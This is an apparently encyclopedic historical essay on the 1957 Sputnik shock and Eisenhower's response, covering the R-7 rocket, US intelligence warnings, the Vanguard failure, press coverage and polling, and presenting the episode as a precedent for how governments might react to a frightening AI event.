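# The Sputnik shock of 1957 as a precedent for technology racing after a frightening AI event

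## What happened in October 1957 and why it is used as a precedent

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. Within a year the United States had a civilian space agency, a new agency for defence research, a federal education law and larger defence budgets, although President Dwight Eisenhower thought much of the alarm was unfounded. The Sputnik shock is this American political reaction to Sputnik 1 and to a second Soviet satellite, launched on 3 November.

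People now cite the episode in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because a frightening AI event, whether an accident, an attack, a disclosure or a display of capability, might alarm governments or the public in a similar way. The episode is also useful as a precedent because American and Soviet records from 1957 are open enough to check the fears against the facts.

### The satellite and the rocket

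Sputnik 1 could do little more than send out short beeps from its two radio transmitters. The historian Asif Siddiqi, in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, describes an aluminium-alloy sphere 58 centimetres across that weighed 83.6 kilograms (184 pounds), including 51 kilograms of batteries. It circled the Earth every 96 minutes on a path that crossed nearly every inhabited region, including the United States.

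Both countries had been open about their intention to launch a satellite. The International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, was a joint study of the Earth and its surroundings by scientists from 67 nations, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*. In October 1954 its organisers called for satellites to be launched as part of the study. The White House announced an American one on 29 July 1955. Four days later Leonid Sedov, who chaired a Soviet commission on space flight, told some fifty journalists in Copenhagen that a Soviet satellite would be possible within two years. Siddiqi notes that no Soviet satellite project had official approval when Sedov spoke. The American announcement helped the rocket designer Sergei Korolev get that approval, and gave him the goal of launching before the Geophysical Year began.

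Sputnik frightened people because of the rocket that launched it. Korolev's bureau had built the R-7 as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead between continents, and for Sputnik the engineers replaced the warhead section with a satellite and a new nose. As far as the physics goes, a rocket that can put a given mass into orbit can also throw at least that mass across an ocean, because a satellite in low orbit needs a speed of about 8,000 metres per second and a warhead bound for another continent needs somewhat less, around 7,000. American officials had already noted a satellite's "unmistakable relationship" to ICBM technology in their satellite policy of May 1955, which survives together with the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U. S. Security* (1957). The policy also warned that a Soviet first might weaken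 other countries' will to resist communist threats.

But "at least that mass" could still be far less than the mass of a warhead. Sputnik 1 weighed 84 kilograms, while the warhead the R-7's designers had in mind weighed more than five tonnes. The rocket for Vanguard, the American scientific satellite project of 1955 to 1959, could orbit a small satellite but lacked the power to lift a warhead, as the historian Roger Launius pointed out to SpaceNews. The worried Americans happened to be right that the R-7 could lift one, and the half-tonne payload of Sputnik 2 a month later made this much harder to doubt.

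Putting a satellite into orbit requires less accurate guidance than hitting a city with a missile. Sputnik's main engine shut down a second early, and the satellite's highest point was about 80 kilometres lower than planned, which did not harm the mission. The same shortfall in speed would have made a warhead land well short of its target.

A warhead must also survive its fall back through the atmosphere, which a satellite launch does not test. In the R-7's first successful flight, on 21 August 1957, the container for the dummy warhead broke up about 10 kilometres above the target. It broke up again on 7 September. According to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*, the rocket could not yet effectively deliver a warhead to any target, and the failure helped Korolev. A new container would take weeks or months, so the military let him have a missile for his satellite in the meantime and used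 the flight to gather data on the engines. This is partly why Sputnik flew when it did. According to RussianSpaceWeb's chronology, an R-7 warhead first reached its target area in one piece in a test shortly before April 1958.

A single launch could not show how many rockets the Soviet Union had. It deployed at most six R-7s, starting only in late 1959, according to Wikipedia's article *R-7 Semyorka*. Many Americans nonetheless came to believe that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles, the so-called missile gap.

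### Who was surprised

The Soviet Union had announced the missile before it launched the satellite. On 27 August the state news agency, TASS, published *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), which declared that rockets could now reach any region of the globe but did not mention the broken container. The American press paid it little attention, and most of those who noticed it dismissed it. That was not unreasonable, because nobody outside the Soviet Union could check a claim about a secret test range, whereas anyone with a suitable radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit.

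There were many other hints. A Soviet magazine for radio amateurs had printed the satellite's frequencies earlier that year. In the summer a Soviet scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come within a few months. Even *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, at first treated the launch as the completion of a known plan. It ran its 5 October report, which NASA reproduces, partway down a right-hand column and reminded readers that the press had already covered the programme.

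Warnings inside the American government were more definite, as Ryan and Keeley (2017) describe in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a study for the journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In December 1955 the American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment, that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958. In January 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council that they could do it early that year. In March the agencies estimated that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 and would probably make a major effort to be first. In May, Dulles showed Eisenhower evidence from U-2 spy planes of activity at a second Soviet missile site, from which Sputnik was later launched.

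The CIA has an obvious interest in this story. Intelligence historian Vince Houghton says in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that such papers sometimes serve to protect the issuing agency from blame. Still, the estimates are dated, and the government declassified both in the 1990s. They show that the White House expected a Soviet satellite at about this time.

The documents do not show that the government knew the launch date, or even that it was sure a launch would come. In July 1957 Dulles called the information on timing very sketchy. On 30 September, four days before the launch, a CIA report gave the impression that nothing was imminent. In 1958 the agency's own reviewers acknowledged that it had said what the Soviets could do but "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Eloise Page, a CIA officer who collected scientific intelligence,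 recalled years later that her unit had the date range by May, but the earliest report Ryan and Keeley found that pointed to September or October is from July. In 1957 the government had a lot of general warning, which intelligence officers call strategic, but very little warning of the date, which they call tactical.

Almost none of this reached the public or most of Congress. The CIA had briefed a small group of senior members, and everyone else had to rely on newspapers. An Ohio congressman who had not been briefed accused the agency of being asleep.

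### Why Vanguard stayed apart from the missiles

The United States could probably have launched a satellite first. In 1955 the Army proposed launching one on its existing Redstone missile. The administration instead chose Vanguard, a proposal from the Naval Research Laboratory, though two stages of Vanguard's rocket were still in development and the Army expected to be ready a year earlier.

Eisenhower had several reasons for keeping the satellite separate from the missile programme. He wanted it to look peaceful, and an unclassified project with good scientific instruments suited that. A separate rocket would not expose missile secrets to foreign scientists or draw engineers and money away from the ICBM, which had priority. The policy of May 1955 allowed a satellite only if it did not materially delay other major defence programmes. In memoirs that NASA quotes, Eisenhower stressed both protecting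 missile secrets and not interfering with missile work.

The remaining reason was legal. No rule settled whether a state could send a satellite over another state's territory, and the administration wanted one that allowed this because it hoped to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit later. If governments accepted a scientific satellite overhead, they would find it harder to object to a spy satellite. Historians still disagree about how much this influenced the decision. In the end, Sputnik set the precedent the administration wanted, crossing borders around the world without drawing a diplomatic protest. On 8 October Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to a NASA monograph on the agency's origins.

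The satellite programme was never as separate from the military as it was presented publicly. No civilian rocket programme existed, so the Navy ran Vanguard, and its cost rose from about $10 million to about $110 million. Officials had also considered the possible loss of prestige, meaning a country's standing in foreign opinion, beforehand. Richard Bissell of the CIA had urged a quick American satellite in September 1954. Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, wrote in May 1955 that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower read the same forecasts but thought there was little to gain from winning.

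Another drawback seems to have received less attention. The missile programmes were secret and Vanguard was not, so the public judged American rocketry by Vanguard, which blew up on its launch pad in December 1957.

### From October 1957 to May 1961

Most of the dates for the first year come from the Space.com article *Sputnik Moments*, the timeline in NASA's monograph, and NASA's *Chronology of Sputnik/Vanguard/Explorer Events 1957-58*.

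- 4 October 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1.
- 9 October 1957: Eisenhower meets the press and plays down the satellite.
- 3 November 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 2, with the dog Laika aboard.
- 7 November 1957: The Gaither committee, a panel of outside advisers, presents its secret report on nuclear defence.
- 8 November 1957: The Defense Department authorises an Army satellite, Explorer, as a backup to Vanguard.
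- 25 November 1957: Senator Lyndon Johnson opens hearings on the defence and space programmes.
- 6 December 1957: A Vanguard rocket explodes on its launch pad.
- 31 January 1958: Explorer 1 becomes the first American satellite.
- February 1958: The government creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for defence research.
- 17 March 1958: Vanguard 1 reaches orbit.
- 2 April 1958: Eisenhower asks Congress for a civilian space agency.
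- 15 May 1958: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 3.
- 29 July 1958: Eisenhower signs the National Aeronautics and Space Act.
- September 1958: Congress passes the National Defense Education Act.
- 1 October 1958: The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opens.
- 2 January 1959: The Soviet Union launches Luna 1, the first spacecraft to leave Earth's orbit.
- Late 1959: The first R-7 missiles enter service.
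- 12 April 1961: The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin becomes the first person in space.
- 25 May 1961: President John F. Kennedy asks Congress to back a landing on the Moon.

### Four concepts and a question

A *warning shot* is an event that causes limited or no harm but alerts people to a larger danger they had ignored. Sputnik 1 hurt nobody, but it made millions of people notice a rocket whose August test they had overlooked. A warning shot can still give people a poor idea of how large or how near the danger is.

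That gap leaves room for *securitization*, which means presenting a matter as a threat to national survival so that emergency measures become acceptable. After the launch, Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said it was now beyond doubt that "the Russians have the ultimate weapon", a missile able to carry hydrogen bombs across oceans. There was still reason for doubt, because the warhead containers were breaking up over Kamchatka, though Russell could not have known that. Someone who accepts his claim will find it hard to argue about cost.

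In a *technology race* each side speeds up mainly because it fears the other will get there first. Korolev is the clearest case. Late in 1956 he set aside a heavy scientific satellite for a much simpler one, in part because he wrongly believed the Americans had just tried and failed to launch a satellite. Days before the launch, he saw that an American was to give a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" at a conference in Washington, and took it for the announcement of a secret launch. The KGB told him there was no sign of one, but he moved Sputnik forward by two days anyway. Eisenhower, meanwhile, insisted that his satellite programme was not a race with anyone, so until October 1957 Korolev was largely racing an opponent he had imagined.

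A *policy window* is a short period when a shift in attention allows proposals that are already prepared to pass. The Army's satellite project is an example. The government rejected it in 1955 but approved it five weeks after Sputnik 1, and the satellite was in orbit before the end of January 1958. The Army could not have launched it that quickly if it had started from nothing.

If an AI event frightened governments as Sputnik frightened Americans, would they speed up, and would their response be in proportion to the danger? The answer to the second question depends on whether we judge the response by what was known at the time or by what is known now. A senator in October 1957 who knew that a Soviet rocket had reached orbit, but not about the warhead containers or the U-2 photographs, had fair grounds for a fear that the archival evidence does not support.

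## Eisenhower's attempt to calm the country

For four months after Sputnik, Eisenhower told Americans that the satellite did not endanger them. He was largely right and had better evidence than his critics, but he persuaded few of them, partly because the White House made mistakes and partly for reasons that even a much better speaker could not have overcome.

### "Never a race"

Eisenhower was at his farm in Gettysburg late on 4 October when his press secretary, James Hagerty, told him about the launch. Hagerty told reporters that the administration had never thought of its satellite as racing the Soviet one, and that the American timetable would not change. The next day he read out a short presidential statement calling the launch an event of great scientific interest. When a reporter asked whether that meant it had no significance for defence, Hagerty would not go beyond "scientific interest".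 *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a Cornell University Press book on Eisenhower's presidency, covers these exchanges in detail.

Much of the official line came from a draft that the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote on 5 October. Dulles (1957), in *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite*, granted that the launch was important but said its importance "should not be exaggerated". He wrote that it involved no basic discovery and that the Soviets had launched first partly because they had taken over Germany's wartime rocket work at Peenemünde. The White House never issued the draft, but Eisenhower used much of it at his press conference on 9 October, including the point about Peenemünde and Dulles's description of the satellite's value as "problematical".

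Other officials were less careful. On the night of the launch Admiral Rawson Bennett, the Navy's research chief, told a television audience that Sputnik was "a hunk of iron almost anybody could launch", though the Navy had not yet put anything into orbit. Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, dismissed the contest as "an outer space basketball game". Both remarks appear in NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, a history of the Vanguard project. Charles Wilson, the outgoing secretary of defence, called the satellite "a nice technical trick", according to Time's *The Race to Come*. Eisenhower, by contrast, told Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, on 8 October that he did not mean to belittle the Soviet achievement, only to allay "hysteria and alarm". But newspaper readers could not easily tell the president's calm from Bennett's scorn.

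Earlier that day Eisenhower had asked Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, whether the Army could have launched a satellite first. Quarles said there was no doubt that the Army's Redstone rocket could have done it a year or more before. Eisenhower replied that the American programme had never given much importance to timing.

That same morning, according to NASA, Eisenhower ordered Wilson to have the Army prepare a Redstone at once as a backup for Vanguard. The formal directive took a month to reach the Army. Meanwhile General John Medaris, who commanded the Army's missile agency, had put his men to work without authorization and was waking at night worried about the money he was spending.

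So Eisenhower had begun to speed up the American effort before he told the country that there was no race. This was not necessarily hypocritical, since he could believe that coming second did little military harm and still want a backup rocket. But he did not tell the public about the backup, which was the only new step he had taken by then.

### The press conference of 9 October

About 245 reporters attended his 33-minute news conference the next morning. Merriman Smith of United Press asked first, wanting to know what the United States was going to do about the satellite and the Soviet missile. Eisenhower replied by recounting how Vanguard's budget had grown, and said nobody had ever asked for a nickel to speed the program up (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*).

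Hazel Markel of NBC asked Eisenhower whether he was now more worried about the nation's security. In the most quoted words of the session, he said that "the satellite itself" did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He immediately added that the launch proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, "and that is important". The full answer is accurate, but the famous half reassured people only about the satellite, and most of those who were afraid feared the rocket.

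Eisenhower also admitted it was "possibly true" that the Soviets had won a great psychological advantage. He said the satellite's weight, if the Soviets had reported it accurately, had astonished American scientists. Asked whether he was satisfied with American missiles, he said "I wish we were further ahead and knew more", referring to accuracy and to metals that resist the heat of re-entry. But the Army had carried out a very successful re-entry test in August, the same month the first Soviet warhead container broke up.

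Eisenhower's best argument was that the Soviet claim to have hit the target area in a missile test meant little, because a country can make its target area any size it likes. He said nobody could judge a missile's usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy. Soviet records have since supported this. In October 1957, though, he declined to give any American estimate of the Soviet claim, and without one he merely sounded sceptical. A reporter then told him that Wilson, his defence secretary, had said the day before that he doubted the Soviets had an intercontinental missile. Eisenhower had not seen the remark and had to guess what Wilson meant.

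The Cornell University Press chapter suggests that Eisenhower might have been more convincing if he had opened with his lack of concern and kept to it. That might have worked for a day or two, but his admissions were true, and reporters had asked for them directly. Flat denials would have lost credibility once the next Soviet satellite went up.

Hagerty had also handed out a written account, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts in the Development of an Earth Satellite* (1957). In it, Eisenhower conceded that the United States could already have had a satellite in orbit if it had merged the project with its military rockets, and he warned against judging American missiles by the progress of Vanguard. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had just argued the opposite to the *New York Times*, saying that if the Americans had an intercontinental missile, they would easily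 have launched a satellite. This was a poor inference because the Americans had deliberately kept their satellite rocket separate from their military ones. Still, the United States did not yet have a working intercontinental missile, and Khrushchev's argument could be explained in one sentence, whereas Eisenhower's took a page and a half of programme history.

### Bronk and Larson on 10 October

The following day the president met the National Security Council, his senior committee on defence and foreign policy. He joked that he was beginning to feel numb on the subject of the satellite. The minutes show that his advisers were less relaxed in private than the public statements implied. Quarles said Soviet rocketry was even more advanced than the government had believed.

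Bronk was "very greatly concerned" that American scientists might get drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians did, and he wanted the government to keep to its satellite plan. Eisenhower, who had ordered the Army backup two days before, agreed. He told everyone present to say, if Congress or the press asked, that the country had a good plan and would stick to it.

Arthur Larson ran the United States Information Agency, the government's propaganda service. He disagreed, though he began by saying he was not sure he believed his own argument. He said the United States could bear one defeat, but the accumulated damage from repeated defeats would be tremendous. He therefore wanted the country to plan to achieve some of the next breakthroughs first, such as putting a man in orbit or reaching the Moon. Eisenhower said he could hardly quarrel with this if the Soviets were going to win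 every time. But he said the country could not set up a vast research programme in fields it knew nothing about and then try to beat the Russians in each of them.

Bronk's advice was plainly better if Sputnik was a single event, because changing course would have disrupted good work for a contest already lost. Larson's argument assumed that more Soviet firsts would follow, and the next came 24 days after the meeting. But he had no answer to Eisenhower's point about cost, and nobody there tried to work out which breakthroughs would matter to foreign opinion.

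When Larson repeated his plea, Bronk suggested publicising American achievements in cancer research, though he admitted the press took little interest in them. Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, thought the government might have announced the flight of an American missile over 3,500 miles. He probably had in mind a test in September 1956, when an Army rocket flew 3,350 miles and reached a record height. The government could have publicised that achievement but had not done so in the year since.

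### The "good turn"

In private, officials also welcomed the precedent Sputnik had set for satellites to pass over other countries. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* attributes the 8 October remark about a "good turn" to Quarles, while the Cornell chapter attributes it to Eisenhower. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days later, Quarles made the same point about free passage to the council.

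Free passage was an old aim, and the Air Force was already working on a reconnaissance satellite to replace the U-2 spy plane. Quarles therefore did not invent this benefit of Sputnik, although he had a motive to look for one because his programme had just come second.

Eisenhower could not calm the public by saying that Sputnik had opened the Soviet Union to American cameras, because the boast might have provoked an objection to overflight that no one had yet raised. At the press conference, May Craig, of a newspaper in Portland, Maine, asked whether satellites would be important for watching other countries. Eisenhower answered "Not at this time, no" and added that such things were a long way off, although he had asked about an American reconnaissance satellite the day before.

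A meeting on 7 February 1958, a week after the first American satellite reached orbit, showed more clearly what Eisenhower hoped to do with free passage. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958), his science adviser, James Killian, and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, proposed a satellite that would photograph the ground. It would circle the Earth three times without sending any radio signal, then eject its film in a capsule for recovery.

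### The photographs he could not show

Eisenhower's confidence rested largely on photographs from U-2 planes, which had flown over the Soviet Union at 70,000 feet since 1956. Each plane photographed a strip about 125 miles wide and 3,000 miles long. According to the Cornell University Press chapter, these flights showed him that the Soviet missile was still in early testing, that the Soviets had made no preparations to deploy it, and that they were at most a few months ahead.

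Allen Dulles of the CIA advised Eisenhower to tell the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from high altitude, but Eisenhower refused. In the month after Sputnik, he wrote to his friend Swede Hazlett that there were many things he did not mention publicly, some of which "would do much to allay the fears of our own people".

Eisenhower had good reason to refuse to announce the flights. They violated Soviet airspace, and he admitted that he would treat a similar Soviet flight over the United States as an act of war. Announcing them might have ended them, and the government would then have lost its best view of the Soviet missile programme.

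According to the Cornell chapter, disclosing the photographs would have silenced Eisenhower's critics. That seems too strong. The cameras recorded only strips of an enormous country, and a determined senator could always suppose that the missiles stood somewhere between them. But the photographs would have given doubters something to examine. Without them, Eisenhower could only ask people to trust his judgement, and he could not tell them how much of it came from evidence they had never seen. He also could not point out that the Soviets needed such a powerful rocket partly because they could not yet make their equipment small and light, since neither he nor the council knew this yet.

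### Two speeches in November

In October, Eisenhower remarked that the Russians had so far put "one small ball in the air". Less than four weeks later, on 3 November, they launched Sputnik 2, which was about six times as heavy as the first satellite. The second launch made it harder to dismiss the first as an isolated stunt.

Eisenhower had already planned a series of televised speeches, and he wanted them to do more than reassure the public. In mid-October he told his scientific advisers that people were alarmed and thinking about science, and that perhaps this alarm "could be turned to a collective result". He wanted better science teaching and more respect for scientists. But frightened people were easier to recruit for this than calm ones, so reassuring the public could make that harder to achieve.

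In the first speech, which Eisenhower gave from the Oval Office on 7 November and Time reported at length, he promised to set out the facts, "the rough with the smooth". He said the military strength of the free world was "distinctly greater" than that of the communist countries. Beside his desk he had the nose cone of an Army missile that had gone hundreds of miles into space and come back intact. It solved the problem that had destroyed the Soviet warhead containers, although viewers could not have known about the Soviet failures. He then warned twice that in the years ahead "we could fall behind". He announced the appointment of Killian and of a director for guided missiles with authority over all the armed services.

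Some of the doubt came from Eisenhower's own military. His main evidence that the country was safe was its bombers. He had described the B-52, with its jet tankers, as standard equipment, and the supersonic B-58 as its successor. Air Force officers pointed out to Time that only 30 of the tankers were in service, with four more arriving each month, and that nobody had announced a production contract for the B-58.

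Eisenhower gave the second speech in Oklahoma City on 13 November. *Radio and Television Address to the American People on "Our Future Security"* (Eisenhower, 1957) made what was probably his strongest case. He said it would be some time before either side's long-range missiles had even a small fraction of the destructive power of the existing American bombers. His technicians had told him that more money would not markedly speed up the development of such missiles. He also proposed a test for space projects that included no separate category for prestige. The cost of a purely scientific project should fit the science, and any project with some value for defence should compete with other defence projects on that basis.

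In the same speech, Eisenhower warned of "danger ahead for free men everywhere". He recalled that Hitler had announced his plans in a book and that too few people had believed him. He called the Soviet lead in training scientists and engineers the most critical problem. Although he was trying to calm the country, these passages presented the issue as an urgent security threat. If the Soviet leaders were another Hitler, a careful comparison of costs could look like complacency. The Associated Press story in The Harvard Crimson's *Eisenhower Dulles Speak for Strong Steps* (1957) opened with the danger ahead. Below it, the paper printed a warning John Foster Dulles had given that day in Washington, that Americans might have to give up "some small marginal freedoms".

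Eisenhower said the country was safe now but might be less safe in ten years if it neglected science. Both claims could be true, but a listener who wanted to know whether to worry got two answers in one evening, both backed by his authority as a former general. A third speech, planned for Cleveland, might have made the point more simply, but he never gave it because he had a mild stroke on 25 November that left him struggling for words for about two days.

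### What the approval figures can show

Gallup polls found that 79 percent of Americans approved of Eisenhower in January 1957 and 57 percent in November. Sputnik may not explain all of this 22-point drop.

Other events in those ten months may also have contributed to the loss. In September Eisenhower sent federal troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce the integration of a high school, and reporters were still asking him about it at the Sputnik press conference. The economy was sliding into recession. The January figure dates from the month of his second inauguration, soon after he won re-election by a wide margin. Two polls taken so far apart are not enough to separate these causes. That would require at least a poll from the last days of September, after the troops arrived and before Sputnik was launched. The Cornell University Press chapter says only that Sputnik "certainly did not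 help", and the figures don't support a much stronger claim.

Eisenhower's approval ratings are a poor measure of whether his speeches worked. People could believe him about Soviet missiles and still disapprove of him because they had lost their jobs. His polls were already bad when he spoke in Oklahoma City, but Time's *Answer in Oklahoma* described cheering crowds and a hall that roared when he said "Oh yeah?" in answer to Khrushchev's threat to bury the West.

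### The launch he had promised

The worst damage came from a sentence in the written statement of 9 October, which said that the first Vanguard test vehicle carrying a small satellite was due for launch in December. John Hagen, the project's director, had just explained to Eisenhower that no complete Vanguard had ever flown and that the December rocket, TV-3, was meant to test the launching vehicle. If its four-pound satellite reached orbit, the engineers would regard that as "a bonus". The announcement dismayed Hagen's team, because the press now expected an American satellite by the end of the year.

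NASA defends the statement's wording, arguing that the White House had promised only a launch and that reporters failed to distinguish a launch from an orbit. This defense is generous to the White House. When a reporter asked about the December satellite at the press conference, Eisenhower said the plan for the first one was "merely to let it orbit" while the engineers checked their equipment, which gave listeners fair reason to expect an orbit.

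The engineers now had to hurry, so they launched TV-3 with an uncoated combustion chamber in its second stage. They would have preferred a coated one, but fitting it would have taken too long. The rocket failed before the second stage could fire.

High winds, a frozen valve and an exhausted crew forced the satellite launch to be postponed on 4 December. At the National Security Council the next day, John Foster Dulles said angrily that the publicity had made the United States "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 347th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Eisenhower wanted to stop such publicity but did not know how, and asked whether they could launch from a desert instead. Quarles explained that the government was "hoist by our own petard". It had presented the satellite as open science and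 promised to tell the world's scientists about each attempt so that they could be ready to track it. The Soviets, by contrast, had announced Sputnik only once it was in orbit.

On 6 December the Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back and exploded. The satellite flew clear of the fire and lay on the ground, still transmitting. The rocket's builder, the Martin Company, blamed low pressure in a fuel tank. General Electric, which had made the engine, blamed a fuel line that Martin's workers had loosened by climbing on it. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in Martin's shares for an hour and a half. At the United Nations, Soviet delegates asked the Americans whether they would like aid under a programme for backward nations.

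In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* of the same day, Killian noted that spokesmen were already under official guidance not to arouse "unfounded expectations" about launch dates. That guidance was dated 1 November, more than three weeks after the White House had named December. Killian also said the secrecy Dulles wanted was impractical, because reporters watched the Florida base too closely for anyone to hide a major launch and no other site was safe.

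### From Vanguard to Explorer 1

By January the administration was behaving as though it were in a race. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting* describes a meeting with Republican leaders of Congress on 7 January, at which Senator William Knowland wanted a satellite up soon to keep demands on the budget from "going hog wild". Eisenhower complained that the psychological value of beating the Russians had come up only very recently. He was misremembering, since his own satellite policy had included a warning about it in 1955, and he had said at the October press conference that the subject had come up more than once.

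Two weeks later Eisenhower said that both satellite projects, Vanguard and the Army's, belonged among the programmes with the highest priority, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The National Security Council put them on the same list as the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles, as Gleason recorded in *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting*. In October Eisenhower had stressed that the satellite had never had the same priority as the missiles.

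The Army launched Explorer 1 on the night of 31 January, 84 days after the Pentagon announced that it had authorised the launch. On the night of Sputnik, Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket engineers, had asked for sixty days, and Medaris had changed that to ninety. Eisenhower told Hagerty he felt a lot better and asked him not to make "too great a hullabaloo" about the launch.

### Divine's verdict

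In *The Sputnik Challenge*, the historian Robert Divine judged that Eisenhower was right to refuse hasty or extreme measures but failed at "convincing the American people that all was well in the world". Many historians have since taken a similar view.

The praise for Eisenhower's restraint is fairly well deserved, and not only in hindsight. A crash programme made little sense on the evidence he had. He knew from the U-2 flights that the Soviets were not deploying missiles, and he knew that American missile spending had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

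But Divine separates the policy from the persuasion too neatly, because a policy choice had created much of the problem that Eisenhower's speeches were supposed to solve. Eisenhower later admitted that it would have been easier to use the Redstone, a military rocket, from the beginning. If he had, the United States would probably have launched first, but he would have risked losing a clean precedent for the free passage of satellites over other countries. He may have overestimated the difficulty of setting that precedent, since nobody protested at Sputnik, which also flew on a military rocket. But nobody can know how Moscow would have treated an American satellite that arrived first.

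Because Eisenhower failed to calm the country, he accepted about $2 billion in extra defence spending that he thought unnecessary. Sputnik, the Gaither Report and talk of a missile gap had made it hard for him to refuse.

The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked and that the alarm came mainly from politicians and journalists, with help from scientists and defence companies who hoped for government money. If he is right, Eisenhower's speeches to the whole country were aimed at the wrong audience. Senator Stuart Symington, a leading contender for the next Democratic presidential nomination, had little to gain from being reassured. Within hours of the launch, he blamed Eisenhower's thrift for Soviet superiority in missiles.

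Better wording would have helped a little. The White House could have left December out of its statement and kept Bennett and Adams away from reporters. Most importantly, Eisenhower could have answered Merriman Smith's opening question truthfully by saying that he had told the Army to get a rocket ready. This would have weakened the claim that there was no race, but he gave up that claim within a month anyway.

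Different wording probably would not have done much more to calm the country. People could hear Sputnik on a radio, but they had to take Eisenhower's word about the state of Soviet missiles because he could not show them his evidence. Explorer 1 finally gave them an American success they could check for themselves, but it did not settle the matter, and two months later Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency.

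## Press coverage, public opinion and prestige abroad

Most Americans probably were not frightened by Sputnik in October 1957, although Eisenhower spoke that autumn as though they were. The alarm began among journalists, politicians and officials. More of the public seems to have come to share it over the winter, and some of it spread from Washington to allied countries. Nikita Khrushchev expected little from the satellite until he saw how Western newspapers reacted to it.

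Polls from autumn 1957 do not fit well with the many accounts that still describe a frightened nation. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and the Space Race* says Americans reacted with "a great deal of fear", and The Globalist's *America and Sputnik* (2004) claims that the more officials told people not to worry, the more they panicked.

### The front pages

On 5 October the New York Times announced the launch in three rows of half-inch capitals across its entire front page. The Milwaukee Sentinel gave it a small headline and a short article on page three. Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, used the two papers as examples of the extremes of American opinion when he reviewed the evidence at a Washington seminar a year later. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) reports that he thought most Americans' reactions were closer to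 the Sentinel's.

Most national press coverage was closer to New York's. The Washington Post also ran a banner headline of the kind editors normally kept for events such as Pearl Harbor, according to American Heritage (1997). Newsweek threw away 1.3 million printed covers about Detroit's new cars and replaced them with one about the satellite. Life published an article titled "The Case for Being Panicky".

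Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* examines five large newspapers, Life and the trade magazine Aviation Week, and finds that within about two days the American media were presenting Sputnik as evidence of Soviet missile superiority. An unnamed Vanguard official told the Atlanta Constitution that a country able to launch a satellite "can drop ICBMs on us". Few reporters could judge such a claim. The historian Walter McDougall, whom Wilkinson quotes, compares the press to a new teacher who stays one chapter ahead of the class. Some articles, though, simply praised the Soviet achievement.

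A more damaging story came in the third week, when Aviation Week revealed on 21 October that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Its editor, Robert Hotz, was furious that almost everyone except the American public had known about them, and he presented the secrecy as a cover-up. The story might also have reassured people, since it showed that the government was watching Soviet tests closely. The magazine also claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed ICBM technology since at least 1956, although its R-7 missile did not fly successfully until August 1957.

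Other writers blamed American comfort. The New York Post agreed with Eisenhower that Sputnik could not hurt anyone, but called the United States "a have-not nation" that was better at making washing machines than satellites. Michael was unimpressed by the many calls to tighten belts and work harder, because the people making them knew so little about missiles that it was unclear what they were asking for.

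Readers' letters, which Wilkinson also studied, show a wider range of opinion. Sylvan Gotshal wrote to the New York Times that Sputnik was more dangerous for the country's future than Pearl Harbor, and wanted an urgent military response. Allen Klein, who feared that satellites might one day spy or carry chemical weapons, urged disarmament in a letter to the Washington Post. Alfred Machado of New Bedford, Massachusetts, warned Aviation Week that Soviet satellites could broadcast "transmutation beams" and make American bombs no more explosive than iron. Other readers replied that he had misunderstood the science.

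But people who write letters are a poor sample of the public. Raymond Bauer, a social psychologist at Harvard, gave the seminar an example from the tariff debates of the mid-1950s. Polls showed that a majority supported the Reciprocal Trade Act, which allowed lower tariffs, while 90 percent of the mail Congress received on the subject favoured protection.

### The first polls

In the most useful poll in Michael's review, by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 percent of respondents believed the United States had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36 percent that it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent that it was at least level. Gallup found that 50 percent of respondents in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik had hurt American prestige, but 60 percent expected the United States to make the next great advance.

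Only about half of the people Gallup questioned were surprised by Sputnik. When pollsters in Baltimore asked how the Russians had managed the launch, 54 percent did not know and 25 percent said that the Russians tried harder. When Gallup asked a similar question, 20 percent credited German scientists.

Two months after the first launch, only an estimated 4 percent of Americans had seen either satellite, so very few can have been frightened by the sight of Sputnik. This weakens The Globalist's claim that people's ability to see and hear it was "all-important" to its effect, although radio and television did broadcast the beeps.

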